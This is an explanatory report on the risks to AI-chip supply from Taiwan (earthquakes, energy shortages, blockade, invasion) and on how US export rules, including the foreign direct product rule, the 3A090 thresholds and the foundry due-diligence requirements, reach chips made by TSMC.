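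These advantages explain why one company leads, and government money partly explains why its fabs are in Taiwan. Taiwan has at times offered tax credits worth up to 35 percent of a fab's capital spending. The 2021 study valued Taiwan's incentives at 25 to 30 percent of a fab's ten-year cost, compared with 10 to 15 percent in the United States and Europe. Before the US subsidies of 2022, an advanced logic fab cost about 28 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea.

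The other part is proximity. Taiwan's government set up science parks, most famously at Hsinchu, and encouraged chipmakers to work with the engineering universities there. When a machine fails or a new process gives bad results, the supplier's specialists and the company's own researchers can reach the fab floor the same day. Building a workforce with decades of experience takes much longer than matching a subsidy, which a government can do in one budget.

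Dies made in the United States still need advanced packaging. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* notes that this often happens in Taiwan, where most of the capacity is. If flights and ships to the island stopped, those dies would pile up in Arizona. Intel sells advanced packaging to outside customers, but a processor designed for TSMC's CoWoS would need new engineering and testing before it could use another company's method. A US fab therefore reduces the risk to AI supply only to the extent that packaging capacity outside Taiwan also grows.

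### How long different disruptions would last

Earthquakes are a recurring danger, but they have interrupted production only briefly. Jones and Krulikowski count 96 catastrophic earthquakes in Taiwan since 1900. In September 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake cut power to the Hsinchu Science Park for six days, and memory-chip prices tripled.

More recent earthquakes did less harm. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC reported that more than 70 percent of its machines were working again within ten hours. It later estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion ($90 million). A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), partly in scrapped wafers. Each loss was less than 1 percent of a quarter's revenue. The 2024 earthquake struck near the east coast, across the mountains from the main fabs, so it is a poor guide to the damage a large earthquake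 directly beneath Hsinchu or Tainan would do.

Even a brief power failure can spoil wafers mid-process. In December 2020, a one-hour outage at a memory fab in Taiwan affected 10 percent of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. A long fuel shortage would be harder to manage, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy.

The 2026 war with Iran tested this weakness. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) provided nearly 48 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and about a third of the gas came from Qatar, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026). Qatar also supplied 86 percent of Taiwan's helium, which fabs use for cooling and leak detection. Strikes on Qatar's Ras Laffan complex cut its capacity to export LNG by about 17 percent and its helium exports by about 14 percent, and the war severely disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

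Taiwan's state-owned gas importer, CPC, bought replacement cargoes from the United States, Australia and elsewhere, including some that had been bound for Japan and South Korea. The government expected CPC's extra costs for oil and gas to reach about $6.5 billion by the middle of the year. TSMC told Simorre in April that it had seen no significant impact. It had expanded its helium recycling after earlier shortages, and recovery rates in the industry reach 80 to 90 percent. Smaller chipmakers without recycling equipment faced longer delivery times and lower profits, and the price of helium nearly doubled in some cases. TSMC's revenue kept rising through the third quarter.

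Taiwan passed this test because it could pay more and ships could still reach its ports. China could block that access. Taiwanese law requires only 11 days of gas stocks, rising to 14 days in 2027, according to The Deep Dive's *Taiwan Chips In Limbo*. Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On* cites an energy researcher's estimate that the reserves would last about 11 days in winter but only about seven in summer, when air conditioning raises demand.

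China could begin with a quarantine, in which its coast guard stops and inspects ships in the name of customs enforcement. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at the launch of a war-game report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. This makes it harder for other countries to decide how to respond. Fabs could keep working if the inspectors let fuel and materials pass. But FDD's *Maritime Protection of Taiwan’s Energy Vulnerability* (2025) warns that only a handful of ships carry Taiwan's LNG, so delaying a few of them could cause a long shortage. A quarantine might last for months, with fab output anywhere from normal to near zero.

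A blockade of Taiwan would stop nearly all traffic. For their CSIS study *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham ran 26 war games of a blockade set in 2028. Each turn represented one week, and a game could cover up to 20 weeks. After each turn, the organizers calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan and how much electricity their cargo could generate. The organizers fixed how far each side would escalate in most games, but let the players decide in five.

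If a blockade let nothing through, Taiwan would run out of natural gas in about 10 days, according to the report's calculations as quoted in The Strategist. It could then generate only about half its normal electricity. Coal would run out after seven to nine weeks, leaving about 20 percent. That is enough for emergency services, but all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop (Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity*). The government could give the fabs priority for the first two months, but they would also need imported chemicals and spare parts, and could not ship what they made.

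Convoys changed the result, but with heavy losses. In one game, Chinese forces attacked ships offshore while the US and Taiwanese navies escorted them from Japanese waters. Electricity fell to 35 percent of normal, then recovered fully by the end of the 20 weeks. More than a hundred merchant ships sank, the two sides lost hundreds of aircraft, and thousands of people were killed or wounded. In all five games without fixed limits, the navies fired on each other, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025). The war games suggest that a blockade would be hard to keep both complete and peaceful for long, though they cannot show how likely any of this is.

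An invasion could stop production for years. Many military targets are near the fabs, cyberattacks or damage to the grid could cut off the fabs' power, and engineers might stay away or flee. In 2021, BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. The cost would probably be much higher today, because the estimate predates N2 and the rise in demand for AI processors.

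### What the cost estimates measure

Published estimates of the cost of an interruption range from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than ten trillion, largely because they measure different things. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that if Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year and nothing else was disrupted, the foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue and makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion. The device makers would lose more because they cannot sell a phone or a server with a chip missing.

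A 2023 working paper by US International Trade Commission staff, which ITIF summarizes, found that 44.2 percent of US logic-chip imports came from Taiwan and that a major disruption would raise the price US manufacturers pay for these chips by 59 percent. US fabs could increase output by 5 percent at most, since they cannot add capacity quickly.

A model of direct chip imports leaves out chips that enter the United States inside finished products, such as phones assembled in Asia. Most chips arrive this way, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* from AEI, a Washington think tank. AEI estimates that the country imported about $40 billion of chips directly in 2024 and another $50 billion net inside other goods. The 59 percent is therefore a useful measure of how hard chips are to replace, but not of the total harm to Americans.

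In 2022, Rhodium Group, a US research firm, estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions, military responses or most knock-on effects. Not all of that activity would necessarily be lost, because companies might find some substitutes or make up sales later.

Bloomberg Economics tried to include the wider damage. Losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent for older ones. The model assumes that factories cannot work around a missing chip, so under a blockade, output falls by 60 percent in advanced electronics and by 30 percent in cars, home electronics and other industries that use older chips. In a war, China would also withhold its own chips, and output outside China would fall by 75 percent in advanced electronics and 65 percent in the industries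 that use older chips. The model then uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate the effect on suppliers, such as steelmakers that sell to car factories.

The model also includes a collapse in trade and a fall in financial markets. In the war scenario, all trade between the United States and China stops, China and US allies put 50 percent tariffs on each other's goods, and fighting closes ports. If an industry suffers from both missing chips and lost exports, the model counts only the larger loss to avoid double counting. Insurance Journal reports the results as changes in gross domestic product (GDP) over the first year.

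| Economy | War | Year-long blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −40% (an assumption, based on other wars) | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |

South Korea would lose 23 percent of GDP in a war and Japan 14.7 percent, because both depend on Asian electronics supply chains and nearby shipping routes. The worldwide loss in a war would be $10.6 trillion. Converting the blockade's share of GDP to dollars at the same ratio gives a loss of about $5.9 trillion. Bloomberg's previous estimate of the cost of a war, published in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, was about $10 trillion.

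Estimates differ widely even for the loss of chips alone. Bloomberg's blockade figure is about 12 times the $490 billion from the 2021 study. Bloomberg counts cars, machinery and the suppliers of every affected industry, along with the effects of tariffs and falling share prices. The 2021 study counts only device makers' sales, in a year when chips mattered less to the economy.

Duration may be the weakest assumption in Bloomberg's totals. Bloomberg uses a full year for both scenarios to make them comparable, but it considers a war of a few months plausible and expects a blockade to end much sooner than a year. The CSIS games support that expectation, since Taiwan would have almost no electricity for industry after about two months without supplies. A shorter crisis would cost less, but not proportionally less, because idle fabs could take months to resume exports.

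Other assumptions may make the totals too low. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss in a war would exceed 15 percent of world GDP. The 62 percent share is an average for advanced logic, and some products have no other source. Bloomberg's analysts think Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales, while carmakers get about 18 percent of their chips from Taiwan. AI processors are closer to the iPhone than to cars in this respect. Investors have also bet heavily on AI, so the market could fall further than it does in the model. For a war, the model assumes a market shock about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

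### Six months without new AI processors

Inventories would cover only a small part of a long interruption. Bloomberg expects stocks of chips to run out within weeks of a blockade. A blockade would also trap unfinished AI processors in Taiwan, where much of the work is done during the roughly 16 weeks between cutting a wafer and shipping the processor. By contrast, if an earthquake closed the fabs but spared the packaging plants, processors could keep shipping for up to 16 weeks.

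An interruption would slow the very fast growth of computing capacity, though processors already in data centers would keep running. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, or about 61 percent every six months at a steady rate (√2.6 ≈ 1.61). If nearly all new processors come from Taiwan and production is uninterrupted, capacity that starts at 100 units should reach 161 after six months and 260 after a year.

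Now suppose shipments stop for the first six months. Capacity stays at 100, which is 38 percent below the expected 161. What happens next depends on the fabs:

- If they survive and TSMC's expansion continues on schedule, the second half of the year adds the 99 units it would have added anyway. Capacity ends the year at 199, or 23 percent below the expected level. After two years, the gap is about 9 percent.
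- If expansion also stops for six months, the whole growth curve moves back by half a year. Capacity ends the year at 161 and stays 38 percent below the expected level for as long as growth continues at the same rate.
- If the interruption spoils the wafers in progress, new ones have to spend months in the fab and then about 16 weeks in packaging and assembly. Six months of idle fabs could become a year without deliveries, which would leave capacity 62 percent below the expected level.

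A month's supply of finished processors outside Taiwan would reduce the shortfall after six months only from 38 to 33 percent. The shortfall would be larger if computing capacity were growing faster. The survey in the Taipei Times estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. At that rate, a six-month stop would leave capacity 45 percent below the expected level, a shortfall of about 14 million H100s.

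Chip designers could not move production to Samsung or Intel in that time, and both would face the same shortage of packaging. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory would have little use for the stacks they had built for these processors. In a war, South Korea's factories and ports might also be in danger.

AI companies could still get more from the hardware they had. Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year that computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The remaining growth, about 1.8 times a year, presumably came from more efficient models and software and from better use of existing processors. If those gains continued, the capacity to run agents would still grow by about a third during a six-month stop, instead of slightly more than doubling.

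## How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nearly all leading AI processors come from TSMC, so the United States can limit most of the world's supply by controlling what that company ships. But TSMC is Taiwanese, and a chip it makes in Tainan for a customer in Shenzhen may never enter the United States. US law applies to that chip because it is made with US tools and software.

### From a Chinese design to a US license

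The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods of US origin and anything shipped from the United States. They also cover foreign-made goods with at least 25 percent US content, or 10 percent for some destinations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. A processor made in Taiwan has little US content, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on the foreign direct product rule instead. The rule can extend the EAR to items made with US technology, software or equipment, even if none of their parts are American.

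Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI processor for data centers and hires TSMC to make it. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), the analysis runs as follows:

1. The fab must depend on US technology. It is enough if one "major component" of the fab is itself a direct product of certain US technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including test equipment, so an etching machine from Applied Materials would count. So would a machine that a company built outside the United States from US technology.
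2. The chip must be of a type that the rule covers. For AI processors, this means entry 3A090 on the US control list, which sets limits on computing power.
3. The destination or customer must be one that requires a license. China does. So does a company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to its data center in another country.
4. TSMC, as the exporter, must then get a license from BIS before it ships. For shipments straight from Taiwan to China, BIS applies a presumption of denial.

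The more lenient policy that BIS adopted in January 2026 for chips like the H200 applies only to exports from the United States (Federal Register, 2026), so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China.

The design is also subject to US law. If the Shenzhen company develops it with US software, the production data for a 3A090 chip can be a direct product under the EAR before TSMC has made any wafers.

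The 2024 text applied to AI chips only when the exporter knew they were going to certain countries, or to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that the version in force since November 19, 2026 keeps the worldwide scope introduced in January 2025. An AI chip on the list now falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever it goes, and the destination, customer and use determine whether the exporter needs a license.

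### How BIS used the rule against Huawei

BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on the Entity List in May 2019. US companies then needed a license to sell to it. TSMC could still make the processors Huawei designed, because they contained too little US content to fall under the EAR.

BIS closed that gap in May 2020 by extending the direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign fabs made with US equipment. Huawei could still buy similar chips designed by someone else, so in August BIS extended the rule to those. The current version applies to companies marked with "footnote 1" on the Entity List. It covers any item made with the specified US technology, including an unfinished wafer, if the maker knows that such a company will buy it, receive it or use it in a product.

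TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei when the May 2020 rule came out. In July it told investors that it did not plan to ship to Huawei after September 14, when a grace period for chips already in production would end. Huawei had been its second-largest customer, accounting for about 14 percent of its revenue in 2019. Other customers took the capacity Huawei had used, and TSMC's revenue still grew in 2020. Huawei had no comparable supplier to turn to, because Samsung, the other leading foundry, also used US equipment.

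### From one company to a whole class of chips

Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes how the Huawei rule became a model for later ones. In October 2022 BIS applied a similar rule to Chinese organizations involved in advanced computing, which it marked with "footnote 4". It also created rules that depend on the type of chip or its use and can apply to buyers that aren't on any list. The table draws on BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024).

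| Rule | Foreign-made items covered | When it applies | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1 | Any item | A marked company, such as Huawei, is involved | 2020 |
| Footnote 4 | Any item | A marked company is involved | October 2022 |
| Advanced computing | 3A090 chips, and computers that contain them | Depends on destination or headquarters until the scope became worldwide | October 2022 |
| Supercomputer | Any item | The item is for a supercomputer in China | October 2022 |
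| Footnote 5 | Chipmaking equipment | A marked company is involved | December 2024 |

In every case, the item's maker must also have used certain US technology, software or equipment. The same chip can need a license under one rule but not another. For example, the advanced computing rule lets TSMC make a phone processor with a modest AI unit for an ordinary Chinese phone company without a license, but TSMC would need a license to make the same chip for Huawei.

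The 2022 rules changed the purpose of export controls as well as their scope. Shortly before, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production Of Advanced* notes that most earlier controls were coordinated with other governments and targeted weapons and the specialized goods needed to make them. The United States imposed the new controls alone, aimed them at one country, and included commercial products.

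BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It said China was using advanced computers for military planning, electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and supercomputers to design better nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS (2023) added that frontier AI models could help with cyberattacks, automatic target recognition and unmanned combat. It also cited mass surveillance in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims.

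BIS says it did not limit the 2022 rule to sales to the Chinese military because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which shares civilian technology with the armed forces, makes it hard to tell which customers are purely civilian. BIS also responded to the objection that most Chinese weapons use older chips that China can make itself. It accepted that some do, but argued that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers used to design them, need better chips. The case for the controls therefore depends more on what large computers and AI models could add to future missiles than on the chips inside today's.

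### How the control list measures a chip

Entry 3A090 uses two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (A × B + C) that the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by two because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually include that factor, so TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the length of the numbers in bits. If the chip handles numbers of several lengths, TPP is the highest result. If the chip can run faster by skipping zeros, the calculation uses its speed without skipping them.

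The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs and the nanosheets in N2. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding a large, cheap die made with older planar transistors.

The most powerful chips fall under paragraph 3A090.a, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as those with either

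- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Paragraph 3A090.b covers less powerful chips. These have either a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92. Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centers.

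Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. The H200 also has the same TPP because it uses the same logic die, with more and faster memory. Both chips' TPPs are more than three times the limit. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the first part of 3A090.b begins.

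Most N2 chips fall far below these limits. A phone processor whose AI unit performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 400.

### Why BIS added performance density

The 2022 version of 3A090 had no density test and covered a chip only if it had both a computing score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the connection cut to 400 gigabytes per second. They did AI calculations as fast as the originals, so a Chinese company could still train large models with them. BIS concluded that chips below the 2022 limits could be nearly as useful for training as those above them.

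In October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. With a limit on TPP alone, Nvidia could in principle have avoided the controls again by dividing the H100's circuitry among four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and selling four times as many. BIS added the density test to prevent this.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Status under the 2023 limits |
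|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 and H200 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| A quarter of an H100 (hypothetical) | 3,956 | 204 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, because of its density |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both 3A090.a and 3A090.b |

Making a chip smaller reduces its TPP but leaves its density unchanged. To avoid 3A090.a with a TPP just under 4,800, a data-center chip would need a die of at least 811 square millimeters (4,800 ÷ 5.92). That is almost exactly the size of the H100's die, but the chip would have less than a third of the H100's computing power. The buyer could instead use very small chips with a TPP below 1,600, which face no density test, but would need ten or more to match one H100. Connecting them would cost money and waste time and electricity.

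The H20 got around the limits differently, by combining a full-size die with far less computing power. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s. But TPP doesn't measure memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a trained model is generating text, so TPP understates how useful the H20 was for running AI. The United States began requiring a license for the H20 in 2025, and the January 2026 policy for sales to China set limits on both memory bandwidth and TPP.

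New processes will also make the fixed limits easier to reach. If a designer moving from N3E to N2 made full use of the gains in density and speed, performance density would rise by roughly 30 percent, and smaller data-center chips would reach the limit of 5.92. BIS has said it may need to revise the limits over time.

### Memory and the December 2024 rule

A Chinese designer that cannot buy Nvidia's processors can try to build its own, but they will need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS added HBM to its control list in December 2024 as item 3A090.c. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) argues that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and speed, and that such models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

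The limit is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the memory's package. A recent stack delivers 1,000 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimeters, or about 9 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter. The limit does not apply separately to memory already packaged with a processor, as long as the combined device is mainly a processor. A Korean company therefore needs authorization to sell stacks on their own to China, while the H20, with its memory attached, remained outside 3A090.

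On the same day, BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese. It marked 16 organizations, including some already on the list, with the new footnote 5, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. That footnote restricts their purchases of foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

### The dispute over extraterritorial reach

A country normally regulates what happens on its own territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. The US direct product rule goes further by governing whether a Taiwanese company may ship a Taiwanese-made chip to China. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". China's government condemns such measures as "long-arm jurisdiction".

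When someone questioned the legality of the 2022 rules, BIS replied in one sentence that they were consistent with the Export Control Reform Act. It gave a fuller answer in December 2024, explaining that Congress told it to restrict exports that could significantly strengthen another country's military against the United States, and that it reads the act's purpose as including the products of US technology. This is a reasonable argument about what US law allows, but it does not settle whether other countries have to accept US authority over goods made on their soil.

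US jurisdiction is harder to justify the further a rule moves from physical goods. The November 2026 rule also restricts foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access. The law firm says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority.

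Companies and trade groups that commented on the 2022 rules raised more practical objections. They warned that if the United States acted alone, it would alienate allies, invite Chinese retaliation and encourage foreign manufacturers to replace US tools. They also complained that a foreign company could hardly be expected to know the final use of every component it sold. BIS agreed that the rules had increased the burden on foreign manufacturers, and offered a model certificate that suppliers can use to tell customers when an item might fall under the EAR. It refused to narrow the rules, but said it would watch for signs that manufacturers were replacing US technology.

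BIS also planned to propose the new controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. Wassenaar makes decisions by consensus and includes Russia, so agreement was unlikely. The United States has instead sought cooperation from individual allies, and some of the December 2024 controls exempt companies based in allied countries.

### Why TSMC and Taiwan comply

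TSMC has strong reasons to follow the rules whatever it thinks of their legality. Its fabs need machines, spare parts and service from US suppliers, and its customers design most of their chips with US software. BIS can fine a foreign company that breaks the rules or cut it off from US goods, and a leading-edge fab could not run for long without those goods. TSMC also earns far more from North American companies than from Chinese ones, and most of what it sells to China does not need a license under 3A090.

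Taiwan's government depends on the United States for weapons and for any help it might get in a war. It also has less reason than most governments to object to the controls' purpose, because the Chinese forces that BIS wants to deny advanced chips are the ones that threaten Taiwan. South Korea is in a more awkward position because its memory makers have had more business to lose in China.

The rule covers foreign foundries, and they have reason to obey it, because chipmaking depends on US technology. If a foundry could replace all of its US tools and software, its chips would no longer be direct products of US technology, and losing US suppliers would harm it much less. No leading foundry is close to doing this, but each extension of the rule gives Chinese chipmakers, and the foreign companies that want to sell to them, another reason to try.

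## How a foundry must check its customers' designs

A foundry can follow the US rules only if it knows which of its customers' chips exceed the limits in entry 3A090 of the control list, but it often cannot tell. A design file is a set of shapes to print on each layer of the wafer. It does not include the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which depends on how many arithmetic units the shapes form, how fast the customer runs them and how many dies go into one package. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds, in explaining its January 2025 foundry rule, that contracts can bar a foundry from analyzing confidential design data and that a customer who wants a controlled chip may lie about its performance.

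BIS began in October 2023 by telling foundries to treat any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a warning sign, whatever the customer claimed. The foundry then had to ask who would use the chip and for what. If the answers left doubts, it had to seek BIS's advice or apply for a license. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits. A customer could also order dies with just under that many transistors and hire another company to package them into a more powerful processor, which the foundry would never see.

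### TSMC dies in a Huawei processor

In October 2024, news emerged that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart an Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI processor, and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The die matched one TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to Money.bg's *САЩ са наредили на производител №1 в света на чипове да спре*, which relays a Reuters report. TSMC told the US Commerce Department about the discovery and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

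The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and Huawei had all of them. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million processors. A researcher at RAND, a US policy institute, put the number of dies at nearly three million.

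Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating and that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. TSMC said it was cooperating. Its liability would depend partly on what it knew about the dies' destination. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, so a foundry cannot protect itself by not asking.

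In November 2024, before the investigation ended, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI accelerators and graphics processors made on 7-nanometer or newer processes. The Decoder's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of artificial intelligence chips to China* reports that TSMC notified the affected customers and stopped deliveries on November 11. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, but officials can send one without the long process of writing a rule. This one also gave them time to find out whether other designers were passing chips to Huawei.

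In January 2025, BIS added 16 organizations to the Entity List, including Sophgo, and issued a rule that applied to every foundry.

### The January 2025 presumption

Before the new rule, a foundry could generally treat a chip as uncontrolled unless something looked wrong. From January 31, 2025, it had to treat almost any modern logic chip as controlled until a source that BIS trusted provided evidence that it wasn't.

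When a foundry or an OSAT company (an outside packaging and testing firm) wants to export an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the paragraph for the most powerful processors, and that its designer intends it for data centers. The presumption covers logic chips made on a "16/14 nanometer node" or below, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. At TSMC, this covers every process from 16-nanometer, its first with FinFETs, to N2.

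Without the presumption about data centers, a customer could call a small AI processor a gaming chip and claim the exemption for less powerful chips meant for other uses, and the foundry could not easily dispute this. The law firm ArentFox Schiff says this exemption is why the presumption is "a big deal".

Only foundries and OSAT companies have to make the presumption. It does not apply to distributors that resell finished chips, or to complete servers. It mainly affects shipments from the foundry to the chip's designer or packager, the stage at which Sophgo's dies would have come under scrutiny.

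WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways a foundry can overcome the presumption. It can rely on a trusted designer's statement, on its own transistor count if it packages the chip itself, or on a trusted packager's count.

### Approved and authorized designers

A designer on BIS's approved list can vouch for its own chips by giving the foundry a datasheet or similar statement of each chip's TPP and performance density. If both are low enough, the foundry may treat the chip as uncontrolled. The original list had 33 companies, none of them from mainland China. It included Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Google's parent Alphabet and the Taiwanese designers MediaTek and Realtek.

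Other designers can apply for approval. A committee of US agencies reviews the applicant's ownership, export-control record, purchases of advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion. BIS excludes companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), on the grounds that they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

BIS also created a temporary status for "authorized" designers, so that hundreds of smaller companies would not have to stop work while they waited for approval. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in groups A:1 or A:5, which consist mainly of US allies and partners. Neither the designer nor its ultimate owner may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also give the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter, including the names and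 quantities of the controlled or presumed-controlled chips it bought. The foundry fills in a questionnaire about each of these customers, covering such things as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The foundry must look into any worrying answer before it ships.

Authorized IC designer status was due to become harder to keep on April 13, 2026. A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. BIS expected the delay to bring in 75 more requests and add 20 approved designers.

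After December 31, 2026, a designer will be authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application. Read literally, this rule favors late applicants. A company that applied in March and is still waiting would lose its authorization as soon as the deadline passed, while one that applied on December 31 would keep it until late June 2027.

### Counting transistors

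A foundry that packages a chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package has few enough transistors. An approved OSAT company can also make this attestation. BIS initially approved 24 companies for this purpose, including ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

The limits are in Note 1 to 3A090.a. The count must be below the figure shown.

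| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher figure given |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The higher limits take into account that ordinary chips gain transistors with each new process. The note does not specify what limit applies in 2028 to packages without HBM. BIS may have meant the 35-billion-transistor limit to continue, but the text gives it only for exports completed in 2027.

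The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the largest number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter. If that number is 90 million, a die of 300 square millimeters counts as 27 billion transistors and passes, while a die of 400 square millimeters counts as 36 billion and fails. Real designs are rarely packed as tightly as the process allows, so when a die fails, the foundry can run standard software on the layout file for a better estimate. If that estimate is 26 billion, the chip passes.

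The limit applies to the total number of transistors across all the dies in the package. A customer therefore can't get around it by ordering four dies of 20 billion transistors each and joining them later, because an approved packager would report 80 billion. If the customer uses a packager that BIS has not approved, nobody can attest to the count and the presumption stands.

BIS says a chip below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI processor, but it could be one. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometer process, has about 54 billion transistors. Half an A100 would have about 27 billion transistors, a TPP of about 2,500 and the same performance density as the whole chip. It would pass the transistor test but still fall under 3A090.a because of its density. The attestation removes only the presumption, so any license requirement would still apply, but a foundry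 acting in good faith might never discover it.

### What changed in November 2026

The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, mainly covers data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also rewrites the foundry rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says this change is meant to give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories in other countries. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best processors could still design its own and have a foreign foundry make them.

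The rule takes away both transistor counts, the foundry's and the packager's, for some designers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they are the designers located in, or ultimately owned from, any of these places:

- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the EAR sets apart for national-security, missile-technology and arms-embargo reasons. China is in D:1 and D:5.
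- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

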